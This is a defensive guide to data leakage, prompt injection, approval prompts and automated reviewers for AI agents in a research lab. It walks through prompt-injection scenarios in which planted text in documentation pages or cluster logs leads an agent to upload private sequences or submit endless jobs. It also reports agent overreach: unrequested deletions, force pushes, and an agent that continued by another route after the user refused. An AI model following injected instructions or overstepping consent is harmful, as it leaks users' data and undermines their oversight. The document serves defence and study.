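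An approval prompt is a poor substitute for these measures because the safe and unsafe commands look almost the same. `colabfold_batch input_sequences.fasta out_dir` sends the sequences to the public server, while `colabfold_batch msas predictions` uses alignments already in the `msas` folder. The `--msa-only` option also queries the server and only postpones the prediction, though its name could suggest that the work stays local. A cluster's installation can also set the default. Harvard Medical School's *Using (Local)ColabFold on O2* says that the version on its cluster sends proteins to the remote server by default.

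Blocking the server's address catches mistakes, as long as the block also applies on the machine that runs the job. The lab can test the block by running a prediction on a published sequence without alignment files. If the prediction still works, either the model doesn't need an alignment or the block has failed.

### Queries that disclose an idea

A search can reveal what a lab is working on even if the agent uploads no files. If the agent looks up the lab's 40 candidate genes in one request to a public database, it reveals an unpublished list, although each gene name is public. A literature search that pairs a gene with a disease and a drug may disclose the whole hypothesis.

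Claude Science sends web searches through an outside search company, and Anthropic offers organizations no setting to turn web search off. Claude Science's built-in connectors to public databases only read data, so they run without a permission card once the researcher has enabled them, though they still send queries to those databases.

A single query usually reveals little, and researchers have typed similar ones into search engines for years. But an agent may send dozens in a few minutes, and its user sees few of them beforehand. For a sensitive list, it is better to download the whole reference table once and let the agent search the local copy, so that the database's operator sees only that somebody downloaded a popular file.

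### The three conditions for theft

An attacker can steal data through prompt injection only if the agent has access to private data, reads text the attacker can influence, and can send data out. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) popularized this test, and Harvard's advice to remove at least one of the three conditions is based on it.

Suppose the lab's agent can read the unpublished sequences, browse the web and push to GitHub. It opens the documentation page of a small software package, where someone has planted an instruction to upload all sequence files to a repository "for compatibility testing". If the agent follows the instruction, it reads and pushes the files using only access that the researcher gave it.

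If the lab required approval for all three kinds of action, the researcher would see separate requests to read a sequence file, open a documentation page and push to GitHub. Each is normal in a protein project, so to stop the theft she would have to notice how they fit together, perhaps with an hour of other prompts between them. She wouldn't see any request covered by a standing grant she had already created.

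An agent can leak a lab's sequences if it can read them, encounters a planted instruction, and can reach a host that accepts uploads. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the leak even if nobody notices the attack. For example, the lab can block the agent from reading the sequences or from reaching any host that accepts uploads, which also avoids the approval prompts.

Research tasks often seem to need all three, but splitting the work usually helps. The agent can read papers and web pages in one session that has no access to private files, then analyze the data in another session that has no access to the web. The researcher has to check whatever she carries from the first session to the second, since a summary of a web page can repeat an instruction planted in the page. The sessions also need separate folders or containers. In Claude Science, separate projects are not enough, because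 code in one project can read the finished outputs of the others.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent at most two of three similar properties in a session. Its third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changing things as well as sending data. An agent that reads an attacker's text and can delete files is dangerous even if it cannot send data out.

Both rules address attacks and do not prevent an agent from sending private data somewhere by mistake. Such a mistake requires only the data and a way to send it, as in the ColabFold example, which involves no untrusted text. If a lab can choose which condition to remove, removing the private data or the way to send it therefore protects against more than removing the untrusted text.

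### Injected text on a cluster

On a cluster, an agent can encounter an attacker's text without ever opening a web page. Li calls an agent that follows such text a "hijacked authorized agent", because its user's account permits everything it does. The attacker in Li's threat model has no administrator rights and has stolen no password. All the attacker can do is influence something that the agent will read, in one of five ways:

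| What the attacker influences | How it might reach the invented lab's agent |
|---|---|
| A scientific file | A README file that comes with a downloaded dataset |
| A job's output | An error log from a job that ran a collaborator's script |
| A tool's description or output | A file converter that several groups share |
| Shared storage | A file in scratch space or in a machine's `/tmp` folder |
| Another agent | A summary written by a colleague's agent |

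An attacker may plant text in shared storage weeks before an agent opens the file. Shared machines add another risk because jobs from different groups can run at the same time and use the same `/tmp` folder. An attacker who can run a job on the same machine can then plant text there without access to the lab's project.

Logs are particularly difficult to handle safely because an agent that diagnoses a failed job has to read the error messages, so the lab cannot simply tell it to ignore untrusted text. The agent often has access to scheduler commands too, so an instruction planted in a log could make it submit job after job and use up the group's allocation.

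Because agents on a cluster can rarely avoid untrusted text, the lab has to focus on the other two conditions. An agent that debugs jobs should see only the project it is debugging and have no general internet access. Li also proposes labeling each piece of text with its source, so that the harness can distinguish a user's request from a line in a log.

Blocking every other host still leaves the connection to the model provider open. Li points out that an approved, encrypted request to a model can carry protected data. Normally the data reaches only the provider, but an attacker could send it to a different account with the same provider by supplying that account's API key. The harness needs the connection to the provider, but the code the agent writes usually does not. Claude Science kept the two separate in its July tables, which put Anthropic's model server on the app's list but not the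 sandbox's.

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents AEGIS, a monitor for this kind of attack. Each agent gets a profile that lists the folders, hosts and tools its task needs and limits how much data the agent may send. A program on each compute node tracks what the agent does, and a central service can slow, suspend or end the job. AEGIS also checks whether one agent writes a file that another soon reads, since two agents could divide a theft between them.

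AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack that the team built and raised no false alarms on the harmless workflows tested. Behavioral limits alone caught 75% of the attacks. Detecting the rest required matching known attack patterns, which a new attack might not match. A limit on data volume protects large files much better than small ones. The patient reads would take hours to send, but 40 typical protein sequences come to about 16 kilobytes and fit in one ordinary request.

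### Reading, writing and who can see the result

Connectors need finer permissions than hosts do, because one connector may offer dozens of tools. Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals*, which covers its agent Work, divides these tools into read-only ones and "interactive" ones that create, change, send or delete something. Mistral AI considers read-only tools usually safe to approve in advance and recommends that users keep approving interactive tools by hand.

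This is sensible advice for preventing damage, but it does not address disclosure. A read-only tool can bring confidential notes into a conversation with a cloud model, and it can also bring in an attacker's text. It helps to ask who else can see or write to the other end:

| | Only the researcher has access | Other people have access |
|---|---|---|
| **Reading** | Private data enters the conversation | Untrusted text may enter too |
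| **Writing** | Mistakes stay private and she can usually correct them | People, or their agents, may act on a mistake before she corrects it |

Writing to a shared destination deserves the most care. A sent email cannot be recalled, and a colleague may already have copied a wrong result from a shared notebook into their slides by the time someone fixes it. A stop button is of limited use here because, as Mistral AI warns, users should consider an action done once it has reached the outside system.

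Dartmouth College treats every connector as a new flow of data that needs its own review. The review covers security and data-handling agreements and can take up to two weeks. That is a long wait for a researcher with a deadline, but once the college approves a connector, everyone else can use it without another review unless its scope changes.

A connector can do no more than the outside service's own permissions allow. Anthropic notes that restrictions set in Claude can only narrow that access. If the notebook company lets the lab create an account limited to one notebook, that limit holds even if someone later misconfigures the agent.

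### Per-tool approval and standing grants

When a researcher adds her own connector to Claude Science, its tools start without a permission setting, and the agent has to ask before using each one. She can set each tool to "Always allow", "Ask each time" or "Block". She can also turn on "Skip approvals" for the whole connector, which lets the agent read or delete entries without asking. Anthropic says to use this switch only when the researcher trusts the connector's developer.

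If a tool asks for approval, the card offers the same four scopes as the card for a cluster job:

| Scope | What the approval covers | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Once | This call | Frequent prompts, which people may stop reading |
| This conversation | The tool, until the conversation ends | The agent may read an injected instruction after the approval |
| This project | The tool, in every session of the project | The researcher may add confidential data to the project later |
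| Global | The tool, in every project | An approval meant for public data also applies to private data |

A standing grant approves a tool for any text the agent later sends with it. Suppose the agent asks to create a notebook entry, and the researcher reads the entry, finds it harmless, and approves the tool for the whole project. The next entry might include a table of confidential results, which would reach the notebook company without her seeing it first.

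Broad grants are reasonable for tools that only read public data, if the queries are not sensitive. For a tool that writes to a shared place, only the "Once" scope ensures that somebody sees each message before it is sent. Anthropic says that users can find and revoke most standing grants in the app's settings, so checking that list is worthwhile when a project ends or its data changes.

These scopes matter less in Claude Science's auto mode, where the app's check can allow a call to a remote connector without showing a card. Auto mode is available by default to Team organizations but not to Enterprise ones, and it starts switched on for members who can use it. A researcher who expects to approve every notebook entry should therefore check the mode first, or set "Block" for any tool she never wants the agent to use.

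### Can a model sort the tools?

Sorting every tool by hand takes time, and a tool's name may not reveal what it does. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether a language model could do the sorting. Claude Sonnet 5 read each tool's name, description and list of inputs, then labeled what the tool could do (read, delete, send or spend money, for example), whether it handled sensitive data and whether it affected other people.

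Yan collected 538 tools from 36 MCP servers and chose 120 of them, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Three people independently labeled each chosen tool. Yan used 20 of these tools to refine the model's instructions and the other 100 to test it.

The model's full set of action labels matched the human labels for 69% of the 100 unseen tools, and it got the main action right for 90%. Yan also compared the model with a simple search for words such as "delete". Across all 120 tools, the model matched the full set of labels for 72.5% and the word search for 43.3%.

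Yan then simulated a rule that blocks every tool of one kind, such as those that delete. Using the model's labels, the rule missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed. Referring uncertain cases to a person lowered the miss rate only to 11%, because the model was confident about most of its mistakes. Just 3 of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold. When the model labeled 10 difficult tools 10 times each, 5 received different action labels from one run to the next.

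The test set was harder than an ordinary collection of tools, so the error rate in practice may be lower. But Yan did not test tools with deliberately misleading descriptions, which an attacker could write. Yan concludes that the model is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. The model could still produce a useful first draft for an institution with hundreds of tools. A lab with one notebook connector can read the list itself in a few minutes.

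Tool labels have another limit, which better models will not remove. A tool that creates notebook entries may write to a private page or to one that a whole consortium reads, depending on the inputs to each call. The label is the same in both cases, so a write tool that can reach shared pages still needs either a check on each call or an account that cannot open those pages.

### The lab's network and connector rules

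The postdoctoral researcher turns on Claude Code's sandbox inside the lab's container because the sandbox's proxy can enforce an allowlist. She sets Claude Code to stop if the sandbox cannot start. If the sandbox does not run on the cluster's nodes, the lab will have to ask the administrators for a proxy. Claude Code's built-in web tools do not go through the sandbox's proxy, so she denies them separately.

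| Destination or tool | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model provider | Open to the harness, closed to the agent's code | The agent needs the model, but its scripts do not |
| The university's package mirror | Allow; installing a package still needs approval | The mirror accepts no uploads |
| GitHub | Deny | The list cannot separate the lab's repository from a stranger's |
| Public gene databases | Deny | She downloads the reference tables once, so the agent never sends out the 40 names |
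| `api.colabfold.com` | Deny | The sequences must stay private |
| Any other host | Ask, and approve only once | A new host may accept uploads |
| Notebook: read and search | Deny | Old entries contain other projects' data and text from collaborators |
| Notebook: create an entry | Ask each time | She reads the full text before it leaves |
| Notebook: edit, delete or share | Deny | The task does not need these tools |

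The lab also gives the agent its own notebook account, which can open only one new notebook. If the hospital permits the agent to use group averages from the patients, the researcher checks that this permission also covers the notebook company before she approves an entry containing them.

For literature searches, she starts a separate session in an empty container with web access and no project files. She describes the topic broadly and does not paste in the list of candidates. She reads the agent's notes before copying any into the project.

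Her full cluster runs do not go through the proxy, so she turns off the container's network in the job template, since the analysis needs only local files. If the lab wants predicted structures for the 40 proteins, she builds the alignments herself with `colabfold_search` on the cluster, in a folder that is not included in the agent's container.

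## How well people judge approval requests

The lab's rules still send the postdoctoral researcher several kinds of request, including deletions, package installations, connections to unfamiliar hosts and new notebook entries. These rules protect the lab only if she refuses the harmful requests. Many products also rely on their users to do this. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found approval prompts in 15 of the 21 agent systems they examined. They note that a single request to reorganize login code can trigger dozens of prompts.

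### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of how people answer permission prompts. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one routine permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

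Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Claude Code's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. People's refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, the decline in attention from answering many prompts.

With this many testers, chance alone would shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points. A larger source of doubt is that the testers were not working on their own projects, so a destructive command threatened nothing they cared about. Anthropic does not list the commands or say how many harmless prompts the testers refused, so some of the 143 may have refused more prompts of every kind. It also doesn't say whether it chose the time of the swap at random. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

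Anthropic paid for the study and published it to explain why it was making automated review the default. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, wants outside confirmation of the company's claims about prompt injection but readily agrees that people who have to confirm an action every few moments will not keep an agent safe.

### What users do with their prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. This does not prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless. If one request in a thousand were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do not approve every kind of request as readily.

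Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one allow rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have a rule for an interpreter such as Python, which permits nearly as much. It isn't clear whether these two figures are shares of all users or only of those with rules. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point either bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

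Prompts therefore protect less than the 13.6% suggests, because in many sessions no one would be asked to approve the dangerous command. Zhong and colleagues found the same habit in their reports of agents misusing files, where automatic approval by the user contributed to 80 of the 290 cases.

### Yan's simulated day

Yan studied how 113 people in the United States without software backgrounds supervised an agent. Participants followed the agent through a scripted day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet or reading private messages. Each action came with a plain description that named the data, recipient or amount involved.

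Yan compared three designs:

- **Approval of every action.** Participants allowed or denied all 18.
- **Model screening.** A model let 8 actions run and sent the other 10 to the participant. These included all 7 overreach actions.
- **The participant's own rules.** Before the day began, participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. The 5 actions outside these categories ran automatically.

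| Design | Participants | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Total time, including setting rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142.1 seconds |
| Model screening | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120.0 seconds |
| The participant's own rules | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 128.8 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference between them and people who were asked to approve every action remained statistically reliable, but the difference between them and people who used model screening did not. Their rules cut the number of prompts by about 40% but did not reliably save time.

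They did little because participants set 114 of the 140 rules (81%) to "ask", so most decisions still reached them as prompts. Participants then approved 133 of the 199 overreach actions they were asked about. Only 15 overreach actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

Participants approved 67% of the actions at these prompts, compared with 40% among people who were asked to approve every action. Part of the gap may arise because anyone who chose "never" for a category was not asked about it again. But participants also changed their minds. Before the day began, Yan had asked them about similar actions. In 56 cases, a participant had answered "never" but then set the rule to "ask", and participants went on to approve 24 of those actions.

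Private information is the clearest example of a missed opportunity. No task that day required it, so "never" would have blocked both attempts to read private data without interfering with the tasks. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never". Another 23 chose "ask", and 17 of those 23 then let the agent read their private messages.

The screening model flagged every overreach action and passed the request to a person, but people approved 46% of these requests. Better detection would therefore not have prevented these failures.

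Yan's study had no institutional or corporate sponsor, and no ethics board reviewed it. Yan later recruited extra people for the rules group alone, but the result was similar in the original randomized sample. A bigger limitation is that Yan counts any action outside the assigned task as overreach, even if the user might welcome it. Of the people asked to approve each action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travelers would consider helpful. Excluding that call, this group blocked about 68% of the overreach.

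### Why the two results are so far apart

People stopped about 14% of the harmful actions in one study and 60% in the other. The studies differed in almost every way that could have affected these rates.

| | Anthropic | Yan |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Testers hired for coding work | People outside the software industry |
| What they read | A command | A plain description of the action |
| How often harm appeared | Once per session, sometimes after 50 or more prompts | 7 times in 18 actions |
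| What counted as harm | A clearly dangerous command | Anything outside the assigned task |
| What they could lose | Nothing; the project was not theirs | Nothing; the accounts were simulated |

Yan's participants saw a questionable request every two or three actions, so they had good reason to keep checking. They could also understand each request without being able to read commands. Nothing real was at stake in either study, but most people can picture a stranger reading their messages more easily than damage to a test project. The type of harm, however, should have made the requests harder for Yan's participants to refuse, since a clearly dangerous command ought to be easier to refuse than $12 of travel insurance.

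In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) varied the wording of prompts while keeping the frequency of harm constant. Eighty unpaid volunteers each saw one of four kinds of prompt and judged 12 requests, half of them harmful. People refused 45% of the harmful requests when the prompt gave a short description of the action, and 76% when they saw the most informative prompt.

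Harmful requests were equally common for all four groups, so the information in the prompt probably explains much of that improvement. But even the least informative prompt worked about three times as well as the prompts in Anthropic's test, perhaps because the volunteers saw harmful requests so often. None of the three studies varied how often harmful requests appeared, so the effect of that frequency is unknown.

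In ordinary work, as in Anthropic's test, people see many approval prompts, and few are for harmful requests. A lab that relies on prompts showing raw commands should therefore plan on people catching closer to 14% of harmful requests than 60%.

### Scientists working on their own data

Neither Anthropic nor Yan tested scientists who could lose their own data. The postdoctoral researcher has an advantage over a hired tester because she knows that `results/` holds three weeks of output and would notice its name in a delete command. But she may be less fluent in shell commands than a programmer, and she is thinking about gene activity while the prompts arrive.

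Harmful requests in research also tend to look ordinary. A command that cancels job 48213 instead of job 48231 is not "clearly dangerous", nor is a script that prints the first rows of a patient file. People may catch fewer of these requests than the testers did, even when the data is their own.

*From Overload to Insights* (2026) comes closer to this setting. It describes a prototype agent that scientists used with real data and computing resources on a cluster. The scientists accepted the agent on condition that it cited its sources, explained what it was doing and left them room to intervene. To save their attention, the prototype requested approval mainly for code edits and execution rather than for reading files. This is sensible only if the agent can't reach restricted data.

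### How practitioners answer requests

Surveys give some idea of what people look for in an approval prompt. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

| How they handle requests | Share |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
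| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Check the file that the request names | 31.8% |
| Look at the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

The survey relies on self-reports and may have attracted people with strong views about permissions. Seventy percent of respondents said they pay close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's test, where 13.6% of people stopped the dangerous command. A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time.

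Practitioners use a few shortcuts to decide which requests deserve attention. About three-quarters look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and nearly two-thirds do so when a request is unexpected. Almost all (98.1%) are more willing to approve read-only access. These shortcuts work well against an agent that suddenly asks to delete a disk, but poorly against one that reads a confidential file during a task that involves reading files.

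Time pressure weakens even these checks. One interviewee said that reviewing requests defeats the purpose of a faster tool "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference. A researcher who allowed every deletion in her last 40 clicks may only have been in a hurry.

For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than those who did not, so awareness alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. One plausible reason careful reviewers approve actions this way is that they can read and test finished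 code, but have to predict what an action will do before approving it.

### Prompts that show a command and not its effect

Zhong and colleagues traced 31 of their 290 reports partly to approval prompts that did not give the user enough information. In one example, a user asked Codex to replace a single word in a file. The prompt showed a dense line of shell code that checked whether the file existed, replaced the word and then searched for the result, although it could have shown the change in a few characters.

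The same prompt included an option to allow `sed -i`, a command that edits files in place, without further approval. A user who chose it would have approved much more than replacing one word.

A full description of the next step is sometimes not enough to judge a request. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user wants to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look right, because the problem occurred several steps earlier, when the agent made the file.

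The experiment's four prompts gave progressively more help with cases like this:

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
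| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Stating the effect seemed to help further, but with only 20 people per prompt, the difference between the last two rows could be chance. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, stating the effect made no difference, and people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either prompt.

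The most informative prompt took twice as long to answer as the short description, and people refused more harmless requests, which blocked some useful work. The prompt also depends on a program that tracks where each file's contents came from. In a separate test, the team's program missed about 14% of violations that depended on earlier steps. If it wrongly labeled a file as containing only totals, the reviewer would probably believe the label.

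### What makes a prompt answerable

People can judge a request better if the prompt names the data involved, where it is going and what will change. The harness should take these facts from the action itself, since an agent that has followed a planted instruction may describe its action misleadingly. Hossain and colleagues also recommend repeating the user's original restriction word for word and checking the action again if its details change after approval.

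Salerno and colleagues add that a prompt should show whether and how the user can undo the action, since a delete command looks the same whether or not a copy exists.

The meaning of a refusal also needs to be clear. One interviewee refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and carried on by another route. The interviewee could not tell whether the new route respected the refusals. If a researcher refuses to let an agent delete `runs/test4`, she may mean that this command is wrong or that nothing should remove the folder. She can explain which she means in a comment, but only a deny rule or a file permission enforces it.

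None of this helps much if there are too many prompts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that people cannot approve every action as agents take on longer tasks. It recommends reviewing actions in batches and requiring human decisions at set points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. Yan's results suggest an even simpler way to reduce prompts, which is to set the rule to "never" for any kind of action the task doesn't need, because "ask" gives a tired person a chance to say yes.

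### Reviewing a whole plan

A plan lets the researcher make one decision about a task instead of dozens about its steps. She can see whether the agent has misunderstood her before it changes anything, and she can judge how the steps fit together. The 39% rejection rate for plans in Claude Code suggests that people engage with plans more than with single prompts. Some of those rejections are probably requests for a revision, so the figure does not measure how many bad plans people catch.

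Plan review can become a formality too. For *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed 10 software practitioners. Six skimmed plans, limited their reading time or passed quickly through the review. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they expected to check the result later. One said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". The paper also cites an earlier deployment of a different system, in which engineers approved 82% of the plans.

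The team then built Waypoint, an add-on for a code editor that makes the agent divide its plan into parts that a person can check:

- The expected result, and what the plan leaves out.
- The files and systems that the agent inspected, and those it could not reach.
- Each important assumption, with the evidence for it or a test that will check it.
- Unusual choices, with the alternatives that the agent rejected.
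- Checks that show whether each stage worked, some of which only a person may mark as passed.

Waypoint hides the finer detail until the reader opens it. In a trial with 16 developers, Felder and colleagues found that people using Waypoint focused more of their comments on what the software should do and how to verify it than people using the plan modes in Claude Code and Codex. Waypoint users also reported more control, but they spent longer on the review.

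An agent can depart from a plan after a person approves it. One interviewee had seen an agent explain the requirements correctly and then leave some out of its work. Reviewing a plan helps a person judge whether the work makes sense, but approving it should not switch off the rules on deletion or network access, because the agent may not follow the plan.

### The lab's approval prompts

The postdoctoral researcher begins each task in plan mode. She asks for one page that lists the files the agent will create or replace, the packages it needs, the hosts it will contact and anything it expects to delete. She rejects a plan that says only "clean up old outputs", because she can't tell which runs the agent would delete.

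She also changes what the remaining prompts show. The lab can write a script that adds details to them, like the one the University of Southern California uses for `sbatch` requests:

| Request | What a bare prompt shows | What she needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| Delete finished runs | `rm -r runs/test*` | The folders that match, their total size and whether a copy exists |
| Install a package | The package's name | The exact version, its source and the other packages it brings with it |
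| Contact a new host | The host's name | The data that the code will send, and whether strangers can receive uploads there |
| Create a notebook entry | The name of the tool | The full text, the notebook it will enter and the people who can read it |

The deletion prompt is the easiest to improve, because a few lines of code can list the matching folders. The host prompt is the hardest, because the script may be unable to determine what a program will send. She therefore refuses any new host unless she can work that out herself.

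## Using a model to approve or block actions

An automated reviewer is a model that decides in place of a person whether to approve an action. It does not get tired, and one such reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that most of Anthropic's testers approved. But a reviewer can judge an action only from the text it receives, which may not show that a folder holds the only copy of something or that a job belongs to a colleague.

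The best-documented reviewer is in Claude Code's auto mode. OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature, Auto-review, which differs in several important design choices.

### Which actions skip review

Claude Code takes each action through a fixed order of steps and stops at the first one that applies, as Anthropic documents:

1. The user's own deny, ask and narrow allow rules come first.
2. Read-only actions run without review, and so do file edits inside the working folder.
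3. Almost everything else goes to the reviewer, including most shell commands, web requests, connector calls and edits outside the working folder.

Each review adds a delay, so Anthropic reserves it for actions that could do real damage. It doesn't review edits inside the project because users can inspect them through version control. Users can check changes to a committed script this way, but not changes to a results folder that git ignores.

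The second step has exceptions. Edits to files that control the agent or the shell, such as `.bashrc` and Claude Code's own settings, go to the reviewer even when the files are inside the project. Claude Code asks the user for permission the first time the agent's file tools try to read something outside the working folder.

Auto mode also ignores any allow rule broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as `Bash(python *)`, because otherwise the commands most able to do damage would never reach the reviewer. For the many users who have written such a rule, auto mode is stricter than their previous setup.

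### What the reviewer sees

The reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's actions (apart from simple lookups) and `CLAUDE.md`, a file of standing instructions for the project. Claude Code removes the agent's own explanations, because an agent could falsely write that the user had approved a deletion, and the reviewer might then allow it. Claude Code also removes the results of tool calls, so that injected text, which usually arrives in a file or web page, cannot directly influence the reviewer.

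In Anthropic's tests, also showing the reviewer the agent's explanations and the tool results made it worse at catching overreach, possibly because a longer transcript is harder to read and gives the agent's framing more influence. The reviewer missed the least overreach when it saw only the agent's actions, but it then blocked actions that the user had plainly requested.

If the agent proposes to cancel job 48213, a reviewer that cannot see tool results cannot tell whether that number came from a list of the user's own jobs or whether the agent made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for resistance to injection. The problem is probably worse on a cluster, where users normally refer to jobs by number.

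### A quick check, a slower one and a scan for injected text

The reviewer model first gives a one-word verdict without reasoning, and is instructed to block when in doubt. Most actions pass this check and run immediately. If the check flags an action, the model reads the same text again and reasons about it before deciding. Reasoning about every action would be slow and expensive, while the quick check alone would block too much harmless work.

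Unlike the reviewer, the agent reads tool results, so injected text can reach it. A separate program on Anthropic's servers scans each result before the agent reads it. If the text looks like an attempt to take control of the agent, the program adds a warning to treat it with suspicion. To succeed, an attack has to get past this scan, steer the agent, and then produce an action that the reviewer accepts as something the user wanted.

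Agents can also hand part of a task to another agent. The reviewer checks the assignment before the handoff, because it would look like a user's request in the second agent's transcript. The reviewer also checks each action the second agent takes and the whole record at the end, in case something the second agent read has hijacked it.

### What happens after a block

The session continues after a block. Claude Code sends the agent the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block, so a mistaken block usually leads to one retry.

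If the reviewer blocks 3 actions in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets ordinary approval prompts. This stops an agent that keeps trying to do something the user would not want. It also helps when the reviewer keeps blocking legitimate work because it lacks information. Anthropic does not let users change either limit. Approving the prompted action turns auto mode back on, even if the user approves it hastily.

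If an action is blocked in a run with no user to prompt, the agent skips it and continues with other work. At launch, Claude Code ended such runs instead. If the reviewer returns no verdict, for example because its reply is unreadable, Claude Code blocks the action.

### Results at launch

Anthropic tested the first version, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reviewer, on three sets of actions. The miss rate is the share of harmful actions that the reviewer let through, and the false-block rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocked.

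| Test set | Measure | Quick check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check removed nearly all the false blocks but let more harmful actions through. These numbers are now mainly of historical interest because Anthropic has changed both the reviewing model and its rules.

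The 17% is about nine cases. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they leave out any overreach that nobody noticed.

A false-block rate of 0.4% can mean that most blocks are mistakes. Suppose one reviewed action in 1,000 is harmful. Out of 10,000 actions, the reviewer would catch about 8 of the 10 harmful ones and block 40 harmless ones. About five of every six blocks would be wrong, and users could easily get used to overriding them.

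### Mistaking a request for consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one example, the user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes). The reviewer took this as consent to a force push, which overwrites a branch on the server and can erase commits. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one.

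The same mistake could happen in the invented lab. The postdoctoral researcher writes, "Tidy up the failed runs so we have space tonight." The agent treats any run without a summary file as failed and tries to delete 14 folders, two of which belong to jobs that are still running. To the reviewer, the request to tidy up looks like consent to this deletion, but the researcher agreed only to the deletion of failed runs, not of those 14 folders.

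Anthropic tried to correct this error by changing the reviewer's instructions, but every change it tried made the reviewer worse overall. It described the 17% miss rate as a large improvement for people who bypass all checks, but arguably a step backward for people who review every action carefully. Probably few people review that carefully, since Anthropic's testers later refused few dangerous commands.

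### Anthropic's later tests

Anthropic published four more results in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default. All four came from tests it ran or commissioned.

In the tester study, the reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and it did no worse in longer sessions. People refused only 6 of the 116 commands it allowed, so also requiring a person's approval would have stopped very few more. However, the commands were clearly dangerous, so we can probably learn little from the study about requests where the user's consent is unclear. Anthropic gives no false-block rate for this test.

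Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the reviewer by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After seeing some of the successful attacks, Anthropic gave the reviewer more information, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo then tested it again, including on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%, but some of that improvement came from attacks that Anthropic had used to make the changes. On the unseen attacks, the reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

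Trajectory Labs, another outside tester, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios 10 times each against Claude Code and Codex:

| Agent and mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models with checks bypassed | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with full access | 19.03% |

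The Claude models resisted almost every attack with the checks off, so auto mode had little to prevent, and the test shows more about the models than about the reviewer. For OpenAI's model, Auto-review cut successful attacks by more than two-thirds compared with full access, although some of that reduction may come from the sandbox, which full access removes. The comparison left out the safeguards in both companies' browser add-ons, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

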